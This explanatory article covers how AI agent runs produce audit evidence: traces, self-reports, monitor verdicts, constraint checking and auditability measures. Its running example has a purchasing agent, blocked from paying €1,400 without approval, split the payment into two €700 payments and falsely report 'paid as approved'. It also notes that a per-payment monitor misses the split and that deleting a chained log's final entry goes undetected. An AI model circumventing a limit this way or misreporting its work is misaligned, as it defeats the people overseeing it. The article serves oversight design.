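# Returning execution evidence from AI agent runs to governance and audit

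## What is execution evidence, and who is meant to use it?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. For example, an agent can find an invoice, compare it with the order and pay it. The model produces only text, so when it needs to act it writes a tool call, a request to outside software that names a function and supplies the inputs. The surrounding software carries out or refuses the request and returns a result, which the model reads before it writes its next call. An agent run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the instruction to the final message.

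*Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, OpenTelemetry's draft standard for the data that software emits about its calls to language models, includes a worked example. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests a function called get_weather with the input "Paris", the function returns "rainy, 57°F", and the model tells the user that Paris is rainy at 57°F. The model's answer matches the function's result, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this. If the model had written "sunny", a reader would have needed a stored copy of the result, or to check the weather again, to catch the mistake.

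Execution evidence means records of an agent's run that are complete, attributable and protected enough to support a finding about that run, for instance that the agent kept within a spending limit. The harness keeps the records. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses this word for the software around the model, which also manages permissions and connects the agent to its tools. An agent is useful because nobody has to approve each step, but Shi and DiFranzo argue that this moves the work of checking elsewhere without removing it. Whoever delegated the task must find out from the records what the agent did. Returning this evidence to governance means getting it to the people who set the agent's rules and who can change them or switch the agent off.

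### One invoice and four records

Suppose a company's purchasing agent works under one constraint, a rule that software can check. The agent may not pay more than €1,000 without prior approval. A supplier's invoice for €1,400 arrives, and nobody has approved it. The agent makes a tool call to pay €1,400, and the harness blocks the call. The agent then makes two calls, each paying €700 to the same supplier for the same invoice, and both go through. In its closing message to the finance team, the agent reports that the invoice was "paid as approved".

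People tend to call everything left over from such a run "the log". The word covers four records with different authors and different contents.

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains after this run |
|---|---|---|
| Execution trace | The harness | A call to pay €1,400, blocked because no approval was on file; two calls to pay €700, each with the result "accepted" |
| Self-report | The agent | The invoice was "paid as approved" |
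| Monitor's verdict | A program, model or person that judges the run | One blocked attempt; two payments under the limit; no violation found |
| Record held by the system acted on | The bank | Two debits of €700 to the supplier; no entry for €1,400 |

The monitor in this example compares each payment with the limit and does not add payments together. A monitor with different instructions could reach a different verdict from the same trace.

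*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 71 works, offers a way to rank such records by how they were produced. A link in the record is instrumented if the harness emitted it as the event happened ("this call produced this result"), inferred if a person or a model judged it afterwards, and declared, the weakest kind, if the agent asserted it. In the purchasing run, the execution trace is instrumented, the monitor's verdict is inferred and the self-report is declared. The scheme covers only what someone records from the run itself, so it excludes the bank's ledger.

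An execution trace is credible as evidence because ordinary software records it automatically, regardless of what the model reports. But if a payment tool returns "accepted", the trace shows that the tool took the request and doesn't establish whether the money reached the supplier. A verified outcome is a result confirmed in the system that the action affected, so verifying the payment requires checking the bank's ledger.

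An agent's self-report includes its written reasoning as well as its closing message. Wang and colleagues point out that this reasoning is also text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its output, so a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Even if the company keeps the phrase "paid as approved" in a perfectly protected file, the file establishes only that the agent wrote those words, not that anybody approved the payment. However accurate self-reports are on average, *LEDGER* (2026), a proposal for linking an agent's claims to the work behind them, rightly insists that an audit record extend to the observed actions and checks.

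The same software may produce both the trace and a monitor's verdict, so the two are easy to confuse. When the harness blocks the €1,400 call, the block is an event and belongs in the trace. "No violation found" is a judgement about the whole run, and its worth depends on what information the monitor had and how it reasoned. Shi and DiFranzo add that a monitor can share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, context and retrieved evidence.

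Financial auditors had rules for this kind of problem long before AI agents existed. The American standard on audit evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. *AS 1105* rates evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone. It also says that asking company personnel is never sufficient by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. The standard was not written for software agents, but the parallel is close. Reading the agent's closing message is like asking the employee who made the payment, and the bank's ledger is like the independent source. The ledger is still incomplete, because the bank never received the €1,400 request and the ledger has no field for whether the company's managers approved anything.

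Since no single record settles the matter, it helps to keep the records in separate fields. A single "completed" field would have left out most of what happened to the invoice. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) is a case study of a system with separate fields for the agent's claim, the evidence offered for it, the outcome of verification, the acceptance status and the reason for any block.

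### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the purchasing company, auditability depends on what the harness stored on the day of the payments, though the auditing may happen a year later, when someone compares the stored trace with the bank statement.

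Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from their definitions. Shi and DiFranzo, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, hold that accountability also requires a forum, meaning somebody who can question the actor, pass judgement and demand correction. A log may serve as evidence before the forum, but keeping one does not make the actor answerable to anybody. A company that keeps excellent records and shows them to no one could therefore meet Nian and colleagues' conditions for an audit verdict, while Shi and DiFranzo would still call it unaccountable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises a similar question, because it defines auditability as actions remaining reconstructible and verifiable by "authorised parties" during and after execution, and much depends on who authorises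 those parties.

All three differ from debugging telemetry, the technical data that engineers collect to find faults and watch performance. Telemetry may contribute to a system's auditability, and an auditor may read it, but it creates no obligation to answer to anyone. Its defaults also reflect its purpose. OpenTelemetry's draft requires the record of a model call to name the operation and the model's provider, and recommends adding details such as token counts. The messages themselves, which carry the inputs and results of tool calls, are "Opt-In" because they are likely to contain personal data, and software may let users filter or truncate them. A company that left these defaults in place could learn from that record which provider's model had handled the invoice and how many tokens it used, but would not find the figure €1,400. The draft also marks certain fields as useful for sampling,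 which means keeping only some of the records. Sampling does little harm to an engineer looking for a recurring fault, but it may drop the one record an auditor needs.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists four properties that distinguish audit evidence from logs. Every evidence record follows the same fixed schema, whereas the content of a log entry depends on the programmer who wrote that part of the code. Each decision yields one complete record, so an auditor does not have to piece one together from several streams. The records are tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. An auditor who obtains only some of the records can still put bounds on what the system did. Tallam concludes that a log stream tagged for compliance does not qualify as audit evidence. This is a strict standard, and few existing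 systems would meet all four conditions.

Engineers can still build audit evidence on top of telemetry. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) extends OpenTelemetry's format with governance fields and adds cryptographic proof of where each record came from. *Right to History* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that people who delegate work to agents need to know what happened, prove it to third parties and verify that the agent stayed within its authority, but that developers have built a policy layer without an evidence layer. That last claim is plausible as a description of common practice, but it overstates the gap, since Nian and colleagues describe a working prototype that signs a record of every tool call it intercepts.

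### From a rule to a decision about the agent

A governance process consists of the people and procedures that set an agent's rules, review its conduct and decide whether it may continue. Evidence from runs is used in a loop in which someone sets a rule, software checks the agent against it during the run, and the harness records what happened. People then review the record and keep the rule, change it or suspend the agent.

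Internal risk staff usually start the loop. In the purchasing company, they set a €1,000 limit and decide who may approve more. Engineers at the operator, the organisation that runs the agent, then turn that rule into a check, which can miss much of what the staff intended. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, the path of the run so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The check on the purchasing agent uses only the proposed payment and the approvals on file. It ignores the path, so the blocked €1,400 payment doesn't affect how it treats the €700 payment that follows.

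During the run, the operator and any manager who has to approve an exception use the evidence, and they need it before the money moves. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry* criticises existing monitoring tools for detecting violations only after the damage is done, and reports that its own system prevented 98.3% of violations in 5,000 synthetic test flows on a five-agent shopping platform. Nian and colleagues tested a gate called Aegis, which examines each tool call before execution and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. In both studies, the builders tested their own systems on cases they chose or generated. The results make it hard to argue that checking is too slow, but they don't show how many violations such a gate would miss in ordinary use.

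The *Singapore Consensus* says developers should build logging into the agent, while deployers, the organisations that put it to work, should configure that logging for their setting and protect it from tampering. Where several agents cooperate, whoever runs the layer that coordinates them must keep the records coherent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists what to record, including model and tool calls, policy decisions and the outcomes of human review. It also recommends redaction and limits on retention because the records can contain sensitive content. In practice, the operator usually holds the records. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, and concluded that a trace from such a system is only as trustworthy as the party that holds it.

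Reviewers, some of them from outside the company, need different things from the same run. Internal risk staff look for patterns across many runs, such as how often agents hit the limit. According to Shi and DiFranzo, an outside auditor needs to see where each record came from, which version of the policy applied, what permissions the agent held and which decisions the operator retained. *AS 1105* suggests how such an auditor would treat the purchasing run. The agent's "paid as approved" conflicts with the harness's "no approval on file", so the auditor would have to do further work to resolve the conflict. If the company provides an electronic copy of the bank's record, the auditor must test whether the company altered it, or test the company's controls over it. A confirmation sent directly by the bank avoids that step. A regulator may get involved much later, after an incident, and have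 access to only part of the record.

Designers most easily forget the reader who is an affected third party. Here that could be the supplier, whose bookkeeper finds two receipts of €700 against one invoice of €1,400 and does not know that an agent sent them. Shi and DiFranzo think such a reader may need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get an error corrected. They recommend separate views for separate readers, all linked to the same identifier for the action, so that the explanation the supplier receives stays consistent with the event in the trace.

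Whoever has power over the agent takes the last step. The company could keep its rule, rewrite it to cover the total paid on an invoice, or withdraw the agent's access to the payment tool while someone investigates. Published work covers this step much less. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and coded which features each one clearly showed. Monitoring or traces were clear in 37 documents. A checkpoint before a consequential action was clear in 6, an independent validator in 4, a way to undo or repair the effect in 2, and a way to challenge an action in 1, and that document discussed contestable AI in general, not a running agent. The sample was hand-picked, one person did most of the coding, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts cannot show how common such arrangements are. They are consistent with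 a field in which engineers have mostly written records for other engineers, and in which an outsider such as the supplier's bookkeeper would have trouble finding anyone to ask.

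## How does a run record broken rules and verified outcomes?

The purchasing company's harness could log "blocked" only because somebody had already turned a sentence about approvals into a test that software can run. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) sets out this conversion step by step. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. The first three come from reinforcement learning and cover what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it tries to maximise. Besanson adds constraints as a separate part of the specification because a penalty inside the reward can't guarantee that the agent follows a rule. Suppose a forbidden action usually earns a gain G, but with probability ε it ends in a violation and incurs a penalty M. Its expected return is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is below G/(G + M). With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 990, an agent that maximises reward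 will take the action whenever the risk is under 1%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. Besanson therefore puts the rule outside the reward, where software can refuse the action.

### From a written obligation to a check

Besanson's worked example starts from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The article gives no amount in euros, so the company in the example decides that overseeing its purchasing agent means holding any order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, denies or changes it, and refusing the order if nobody answers within 600 seconds. An engineer then writes a predicate, a yes-or-no test of whether the agent is calling the tool that creates purchase orders and the amount is at least €50,000.

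Writing the predicate is routine, but deriving the €50,000 figure from the article takes legal and business judgement. Besanson recommends that each predicate have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history, because lawyers may later interpret the article differently while the code stays the same. Otherwise, a company's records can show full compliance with a predicate that misinterprets the law.

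A constraint in SARC has six fields. For the €1,000 rule, the source is the company's finance policy and the class is hard, meaning that the agent may never break it. The predicate tests whether a payment exceeds €1,000 with no approval on file. The verification point is just before the call goes out, and the response is to block it. The last field, the operating point, sets the threshold and how many wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed payments the company will tolerate. It matters most when the predicate relies on a score, such as an estimate of the chance that an invoice is fraudulent, because a stricter cut-off catches more fraud but also blocks more honest payments.

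An auditor also needs the matching specification to interpret a predicate's result. In Besanson's sample specification, the predicate for large orders is true when an order needs attention, while the one for supplier checks is true when the supplier is in good standing. An auditor who found only "true" in the log could not tell whether the check had passed or found a problem.

Besides hard constraints, SARC has soft constraints, which the agent may break at a declared penalty, and escalation constraints, which require a person to decide. The company picks each constraint's class, and the choice isn't always obvious. Besanson treats the €50,000 rule as an escalation constraint in the worked example and as a hard constraint in the experiment.

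The class then guides where in the agent's loop the check belongs. SARC has four enforcement points:

- The Pre-Action Gate tests a proposed call before the harness sends it. Hard constraints normally go here, as do escalations that depend only on the proposed action.
- The Action-Time Monitor wraps the call while it runs and can interrupt it, for instance when costs mount up.
- The Post-Action Auditor compares the state before and after a completed action. It comes too late to prevent that action but can stop the next one, which suits many soft constraints.
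- The Escalation Router passes a flagged action to a person and stores the ruling. If the person changes the action, the new version goes back through the gate.

Besanson rules out relying on the prompt alone for a hard constraint, because the model may ignore or reinterpret an instruction. Besanson also considers it a poor choice to ask a second language model for a verdict during the run, since its answers vary too. The tests can be as simple as the small Python predicates that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) applied to a tool's inputs and the contents of a database. The paper found that blocking bad calls could raise the share of tasks completed, because it prevented silent damage to the data that would have made a task unrecoverable.

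### Checking the trace against the specification

After a completed action, the harness in SARC records the state before and after, the action and its result, the constraints it evaluated, and the chain of people and agents on whose authority the action ran. Besanson uses the term specification-trace correspondence for a match between this trace and the declared constraints. A Python program tests the match in four passes:

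1. The coverage pass lists the constraints that apply to each action and looks for a recorded evaluation of each one.
2. The placement pass compares the point at which each evaluation took place with the constraint's class. A hard constraint that exists only in the prompt fails here.
3. The response pass looks at every constraint that fired and compares the recorded response with the declared one. If the specification orders a block and the trace contains only a warning, the program reports a discrepancy.
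4. The attribution pass confirms that each action leads back to a chain of people and agents whose permissions overlap.

The program's work grows with the number of actions times the number of constraints. It doesn't need the model or its prompts, so an outside auditor could run it if the record contains the data the predicates require.

These passes could find no problems in the purchasing run. The harness evaluated the €1,000 constraint at the right point, before each €700 payment, and accurately recorded that it did not fire. As Besanson defines them, the passes do not recompute predicates to check the recorded answers, and they cannot tell whether the company chose the right predicate. They also cover only actions that appear in the trace. To address hidden routes to a tool, Besanson separately requires every route to pass through a check. Someone has to confirm this by inspecting how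 the system is built.

The design has a gap in how it records blocked attempts. Besanson writes that every transition emits a record, but in the pseudocode the harness appends a record only after it has carried out an action. When the gate blocks a call, the run ends and the pseudocode passes the constraint to an abort routine that it does not specify. When a manager denies an action, the agent plans again and the harness adds nothing to the trace. If an engineer followed the pseudocode literally, the trace might omit the refused call for €1,400, which is the best clue to why two payments of €700 came next.

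### What the procurement experiment found

Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task with 1,000 orders per run, repeated over 50 random seeds. The median order was about €4,900, with a long tail past €50,000. The task rewarded the simulated agent for total spending, to push it towards breaking the rules. Orders above €50,000 needed approval, first-time suppliers needed a review, and spending €475,000 or more within 24 hours was supposed to slow the agent down.

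The experiment compared SARC with four baselines. One audited orders only afterwards, one filtered the agent's text output, and one used fixed workflow rules. The fourth used policy-as-code, in which a general-purpose engine evaluates machine-readable rules. The table gives the average counts per run.

| Approach | Large orders executed without approval | Overages of the soft spending window | New suppliers cleared without review | Escalations to a person |
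|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit afterwards | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Output filter | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Policy-as-code alone | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

SARC, workflow rules and policy-as-code all executed no hard violations. Each tested the amount before the order went out, and in this simulation the test was always right. SARC had 89.5% fewer spending-window overages than policy-as-code alone. Besanson attributes this to a throttling response that the policy-as-code version lacked, and expects a policy-as-code system with the same response to do about as well. The figure therefore supports declaring a response to overspending, but gives no reason to prefer one piece of software over another. SARC also sent about 160 cases per run to a person, which comes to 16 hours of work for every 1,000 orders at the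 simulation's assumed six minutes per case.

Besanson then tested twelve combinations of two faults in the checks. The predicate missed up to 10% of violations, and enforcement failed up to 5% of the time, as when a monitor is unavailable. There were 1.20 hard violations per run with only the enforcement fault at its maximum, 2.52 with only the predicate fault at its maximum, and 3.66 with both at their maximum, compared with 26.8 for auditing afterwards.

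Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on errors in the checks and not on how many opportunities for violation the environment offers. The sweep can't establish this, because it kept the mix of orders fixed. Its results also fit an explanation in which violations rise in proportion to opportunities. If 26.8 orders per run would break the rule and each has a 14.5% chance of slipping through at least one of the two faults, about 3.9 should get through, close to the measured 3.66. Under that explanation, an agent that met twice as many large orders would commit about twice as many violations.

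Besanson acknowledges other limits. The experiment tests mechanisms under controlled assumptions and cannot predict results in real purchasing departments. The delays for each approach, such as 21 milliseconds per step for SARC, were inputs to the simulation, not measurements. The experiment also did not include attackers who plant instructions in documents that the agent reads.

The audit program found no discrepancies in any SARC trace from the main comparison. However, Besanson reports no test on deliberately faulty traces, and a program unable to detect discrepancies would have given the same result. Wang (2026) guarded against this problem in *Callability Is Not Operability*, a study of how tool interfaces affect agents, by first calibrating the measures on cases known to be positive or negative.

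### Violations that exist only in a sequence

The company's predicate checked each payment separately, but Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations worry about often arise from a sequence of actions. In their simplest example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. The agent may have permission for both steps, and neither looks wrong alone, but together they may leak data.

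Their policy function therefore takes the run's path as input, whereas ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action it proposes. To avoid rereading the whole run before every call, the policy engine keeps a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and whether a person has approved anything. One example policy returns 1, meaning a certain violation, if a high-risk agent is about to act outside the company and the run contains no approval. Another returns a graded score for sending data out, equal to the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched divided by the top of the scale. An agent that has read level-3 data on a four-level scale would score 0.75.

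The engine combines the scores from all policies into the probability that the action violates at least one of them, v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ), where πⱼ is the score from policy j. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so many low scores can block an action that no single policy would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They also acknowledge that current systems use the scores as rough indicators of severity because nobody has enough labelled runs to calibrate them. If a log kept only the combined score, a reviewer could not tell whether it came from twenty low scores or one high one.

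For the split payment, the engine must keep a running total of what has already been paid against the invoice. The policy returns 1 if this total plus the proposed payment exceeds €1,000 and no approval is on file. It would block the call for €1,400, as the company's existing check did. It would allow the first payment of €700 but block a second, identical one, because that would bring the total to €1,400.

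Whether the agent broke the rule depends on what the finance staff meant by "pay more than €1,000". The agent complied if they meant any single payment, but not if they meant the total paid on an invoice. The invoice reading is the sensible one, because splitting a payment to stay under an approval limit defeats the limit's purpose. Still, the staff have to decide which they meant, and engineers have to write it into the predicate. SARC can express a limit on an invoice total, since its spending window is also a running total. However, its €50,000 predicate applies to a single order, so two orders of €30,000 for the same goods would each pass without triggering that rule.

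Other projects have built languages for such rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) offers terms such as Before and After, which a company could use to require approval before a payment. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that judges the whole run and, when the run breaks a policy, identifies the call that broke it. For the invoice, that call would be the second payment. A useful record would also link it to the first payment, because the second looks harmless on its own.

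The running total also has to be kept after the run ends. If the agent paid €700 today and another agent paid €700 tomorrow, neither run would contain a violation on its own. Kaptein and colleagues handle such cases with a shared state that covers every agent in the organisation. Their paper reports no experiments, and its reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the three authors work. That implementation may miss some violations because the shared state can lag when many agents run at once.

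### Five events to keep apart

Logging each call only as "passed" or "failed" would group together events that need quite different responses. Five kinds of entry cover the cases so far.

| Event | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed action | The check found no violation and the harness carried out the call | The first payment of €700 |
| Blocked attempt | The check found a violation and the harness refused the call | The call to pay €1,400 |
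| Executed violation | An action that breaks a constraint took effect | The second payment of €700, if the limit applies per invoice |
| Escalation | The harness held the action for a person to decide | A manager receives a request to approve €1,400 |
| Failed check | The check produced no answer | The approvals database is offline when the agent proposes a payment |

"Allowed" records the decision made at the time, and an action can receive a second label later. The purchasing company allowed the second €700 payment when it was made. If the company then adopts the invoice reading and runs the new predicate over its stored traces, it will find an executed violation. This finding should be recorded alongside the original decision without replacing it, because a reviewer needs to know that the gate worked as written and that the rule was too narrow. Kaptein and colleagues recommend storing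 the policy version in force at each step, which makes that distinction possible.

Some violations also begin after the gate has checked an action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that control robots, where conditions can change during an action. In its simulations, the methods that checked actions in advance did so equally well. Only the paper's own framework also monitored execution, where it had a detection rate of 61.3%, against 0% for the others.

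When a check cannot run, the log can easily be misread. Kaptein and colleagues hold that where regulation demands guarantees, all actions must be blocked by default if the engine that checks them becomes unavailable. An outage of the approvals database would then fill the log with refusals, and a reader could mistake these for blocked violations and conclude that the agent had started misbehaving. If the system instead let actions through during an outage, unchecked payments would look like ones that had been checked and allowed.

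An escalation entry must also record how the escalation ended. In SARC, a request that nobody answers in time is denied, which may reflect a shortage of managers more than any fault in the payment. Kaptein and colleagues also advise running new policies for a while in a mode that logs scores without acting on them. A violation that goes through in this mode still counts as executed, but the entry must show that enforcement was off, or the gate will appear to have failed.

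### Testing the outcome in the affected system

To verify that the supplier received the money, the company needs a postcondition, a statement about the affected system that must be true if the action worked. *ToolGate* (2026) pairs it with a precondition. The system runs a call only if the precondition holds, and adds the result to its stored record of the world only if the postcondition holds.

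A tool's response can't replace this test. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, list four ways in which the two come apart:

- The server completes an action, but the reply never reaches the agent.
- A change succeeds but does not show up straight away when someone reads the data.
- The tool carries out only part of a compound action and may still report success.
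- Another process changes the record between the agent's last look and its action.

The proposed remedy is a read-only query to the affected system that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". For example, if a payment's debit takes a day to appear in the ledger, a query after five minutes should return "unknown", because "false" might prompt the agent to pay again.

The postcondition also has to be specific. When an agent records an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues require that the row exists, the invoice number is right and the amount matches. A test that checked only whether the row exists would accept a half-finished entry.

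Even a specific postcondition can miss duplicated actions, as their experiment shows. They ran an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite through two simulated tasks with injected faults, 25 times per setting. On the invoice task at the highest fault level, an agent that retried without checking reached the correct final state in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. Querying the system before retrying cut the share of runs with duplicates to 20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of querying, because the baseline's prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out the identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request. For an auditor, the more useful finding is that a test of the final state can pass even when the agent has duplicated actions. A postcondition for a payment should therefore cover the number of debits and their total, as well as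 the existence of a debit for the right amount.

The procedure of Mansoor and colleagues is insufficient for audit because it queries the affected system only when the tool's response is ambiguous. The payment tool returned "accepted" for both payments of €700, so this procedure would never have checked the bank's ledger. A company that wants verified outcomes has to run the query after apparent successes too.

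Wang measured how such queries affect what agents claim when tools sometimes report success though the postcondition is false, or failure though it is true. Across 144 matched pairs of runs with three language models, access to verification reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit varied strongly between models. Wang planted the false reports, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary tools misreport.

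Wang also scores whether the run reached the requested state separately from whether it followed policy. An agent that refuses an unapproved payment has done the right thing, even though no money moved. The labels are based on the affected system and the trace, never on the agent's final message, and they include "safely refused", "unsafely committed" and "unresolved" as well as "completed".

The two scores differ for the invoice run. The bank's ledger shows the two debits, so the payment is a verified outcome. No approval is on file, so the run is also a violation under the invoice reading, and Wang's label for it would be "unsafely committed". By reporting "paid as approved", the agent made two claims, and no single system could confirm both. For each claim, the company should record the query, the system that answered it, the time and the answer.

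## What must a record contain before an auditor can reach a verdict?

An outside auditor can run Besanson's audit program on a trace only if the trace contains the data that the constraints depend on. Nian and colleagues generalize this condition into an account of what a record must contain. They start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach, written V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit and c is its context. ν is whether the action complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that protects the supporting record from alteration.

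For the split invoice, a complete verdict would be that the agent made a second payment of €700 (s) after the harness blocked a payment of €1,400 (c). The payment broke the per-invoice limit (ν), the agent was acting on a task from a named employee (r), and the evidence is a signed log (σ).

### Five dimensions and their measures

Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record. Nian and colleagues call these properties dimensions of auditability, and each has two measures.

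| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability: what happened? | Action coverage rate | Relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions |
| | Record fidelity | Needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage: in what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases the record reveals ÷ all phases that occurred |
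| | Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability: did it comply? | Structural policy decidability rate | Policies the record can settle ÷ all policies |
| | Audit detection latency | Time at which the record first makes a violation determinable − time of the violation |
| Responsibility attribution: who was responsible? | Attribution completeness | Relevant actions with the whole chain recorded ÷ all relevant actions |
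| | Attribution chain depth | Average number of links recovered per relevant action |
| Evidence integrity: can anyone trust the record? | Integrity strength | A level from 0 to 3 |
| | Verification cost | Time needed to check the whole record |

A phase is a stretch of the run such as a retry, an approval or a handoff to another agent. The measures come in pairs because each can reveal a weakness that the other misses. A log that recorded only that each tool was called would have full action coverage and almost no fidelity. Phase coverage of 90% could mean that one step is missing or that a thousand are.

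The integrity scale describes how well the record resists undetected changes:

- At Level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- At Level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them together.
- At Level 2, a hash chain links the entries, and a change to one breaks the links after it.
- At Level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

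Of the eleven earlier works that Nian and colleagues compare, only two protect the record in any such way. As worded, the scale would also place individually signed entries at Level 3, although someone could still remove one of them. Chaining the entries doesn't fully solve this. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a signed and chained log, and its checks caught altered timestamps, tool names and signatures. They missed entries deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the second €700 payment were the last entry, someone could delete it from such a log unnoticed.

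Nian and colleagues define ten measures and call a run auditable if seven specific ones meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, describe the quality of an audit but don't count towards the definition. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a company's claim that its runs are auditable means little unless it publishes its thresholds and the policies it tested. Even then, a run could meet a decidability threshold of 95% while the most important policy is undecidable.

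### The purchasing run in numbers

Suppose the purchasing run contained five relevant actions, including the routine steps of reading the invoice at the start and marking it as paid at the end. The last call used a connection that the harness doesn't log, and the harness never stores bank account numbers.

| Action | Fields an auditor needs | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoice | Invoice number, result | 2 of 2 |
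| Tries to pay €1,400; the harness blocks it | Amount, payee, bank account, invoice number, approval status, result | 5 of 6 |
| Pays €700 | The same six | 5 of 6 |
| Pays €700 again | The same six | 5 of 6 |
| Marks the invoice as paid | Invoice number, new status | 0 of 2 |

Four of the five actions appear in the log, so action coverage is 4/5, or 0.80. Record fidelity is the average over those four actions, or (2/2 + 5/6 + 5/6 + 5/6) ÷ 4 = 0.875.

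To calculate decidability, the auditor needs a list of constraints and the fields each one depends on. Each constraint has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record contains too little information to tell, which Nian and colleagues call undecidable (⊥). The last column below shows the results if the company deletes the approval status from every entry.

| Constraint | Fields it depends on | Full log | Without approval status |
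|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment above €1,000 without approval | Amount, approval status, result | Complied | Undecidable |
| No total above €1,000 on one invoice without approval | Amount, invoice number, approval status, result | Violated | Undecidable |
| Payments only to suppliers on the approved list | Payee, result | Complied | Complied |
| Payments only to the account on the supplier's file | Payee, bank account, result | Undecidable | Undecidable |

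Deleting one field cuts the share of decidable constraints from 3/4 to 1/4. Action coverage stays at 0.80 because the log still records the same four actions. Fidelity falls only to (2/2 + 4/6 + 4/6 + 4/6) ÷ 4 = 0.75. A manager who watched those two numbers would see a small decline, but the audit would no longer find the run's only violation.

The remaining measures work the same way. If the run had four phases (lookup, refused attempt, payment and closing), the log shows three of them, with a gap of one step. Suppose also that each action's chain of responsibility runs from the agent to the service that started it, then to the employee who set the task, but the log records only the agent and the service. Attribution completeness is then 0 because no action has its full chain, and the average depth is (4 × 2) ÷ 5 = 1.6 links.

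### Why one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues state the effect of a deleted field as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a policy requires, and let S be the steps whose records could help decide it, including any approval steps. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, the policy is undecidable. The proof is short:

1. A policy is decidable if the record yields either "comply" or "violate".
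2. This requires every field in F to appear somewhere among the fields recorded for the steps in S.
3. The missing field appears in none of those records, so it cannot appear in their union.
4. The requirement in step 2 fails, and the result is ⊥.

The argument holds however many entries the log contains. A company could log a million payments and still be unable to show that its agent followed the approval rule if the log omitted the approval status. The paper acknowledges that this result is not deep, since it follows almost directly from the definition of a required field. The result is useful in practice because it implies that engineers should derive the log's fields from the list of policies before the agent runs.

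The proof treats the required fields as fixed, though they can depend on the run. Neither executed payment exceeded €1,000, so an auditor could clear the agent under the single-payment rule without knowing about any approvals. The strict definition makes that rule undecidable, which is too pessimistic here. An auditor can't decide the invoice rule without approval information, because the €1,400 total exceeds the limit and the verdict depends on whether somebody approved it.

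A record that contains every required field may still not be enough for a verdict. If the harness had stored the approval status only for the blocked call, the auditor still could not decide, because a manager could have approved the invoice between that call and the two payments.

When the record leaves a result undecidable, other evidence may still settle the matter. For example, the bank could supply the account number needed for the fourth constraint. But later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace anywhere, and a signature added later cannot show that nobody altered the record before the signing. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) responds to these limits by relying on a certificate produced when the system decides on an action, and not only on records assembled afterwards.

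### Telling "did not happen" from "was not recorded"

The calculation above assumed that the auditor knew about all five actions. An auditor with only the log would see four and could not tell that a fifth was missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this problem for lifecycle phases. Their coverage measure counts phases that occurred, but cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems could write a marker when entering and leaving each phase, but leave the question open.

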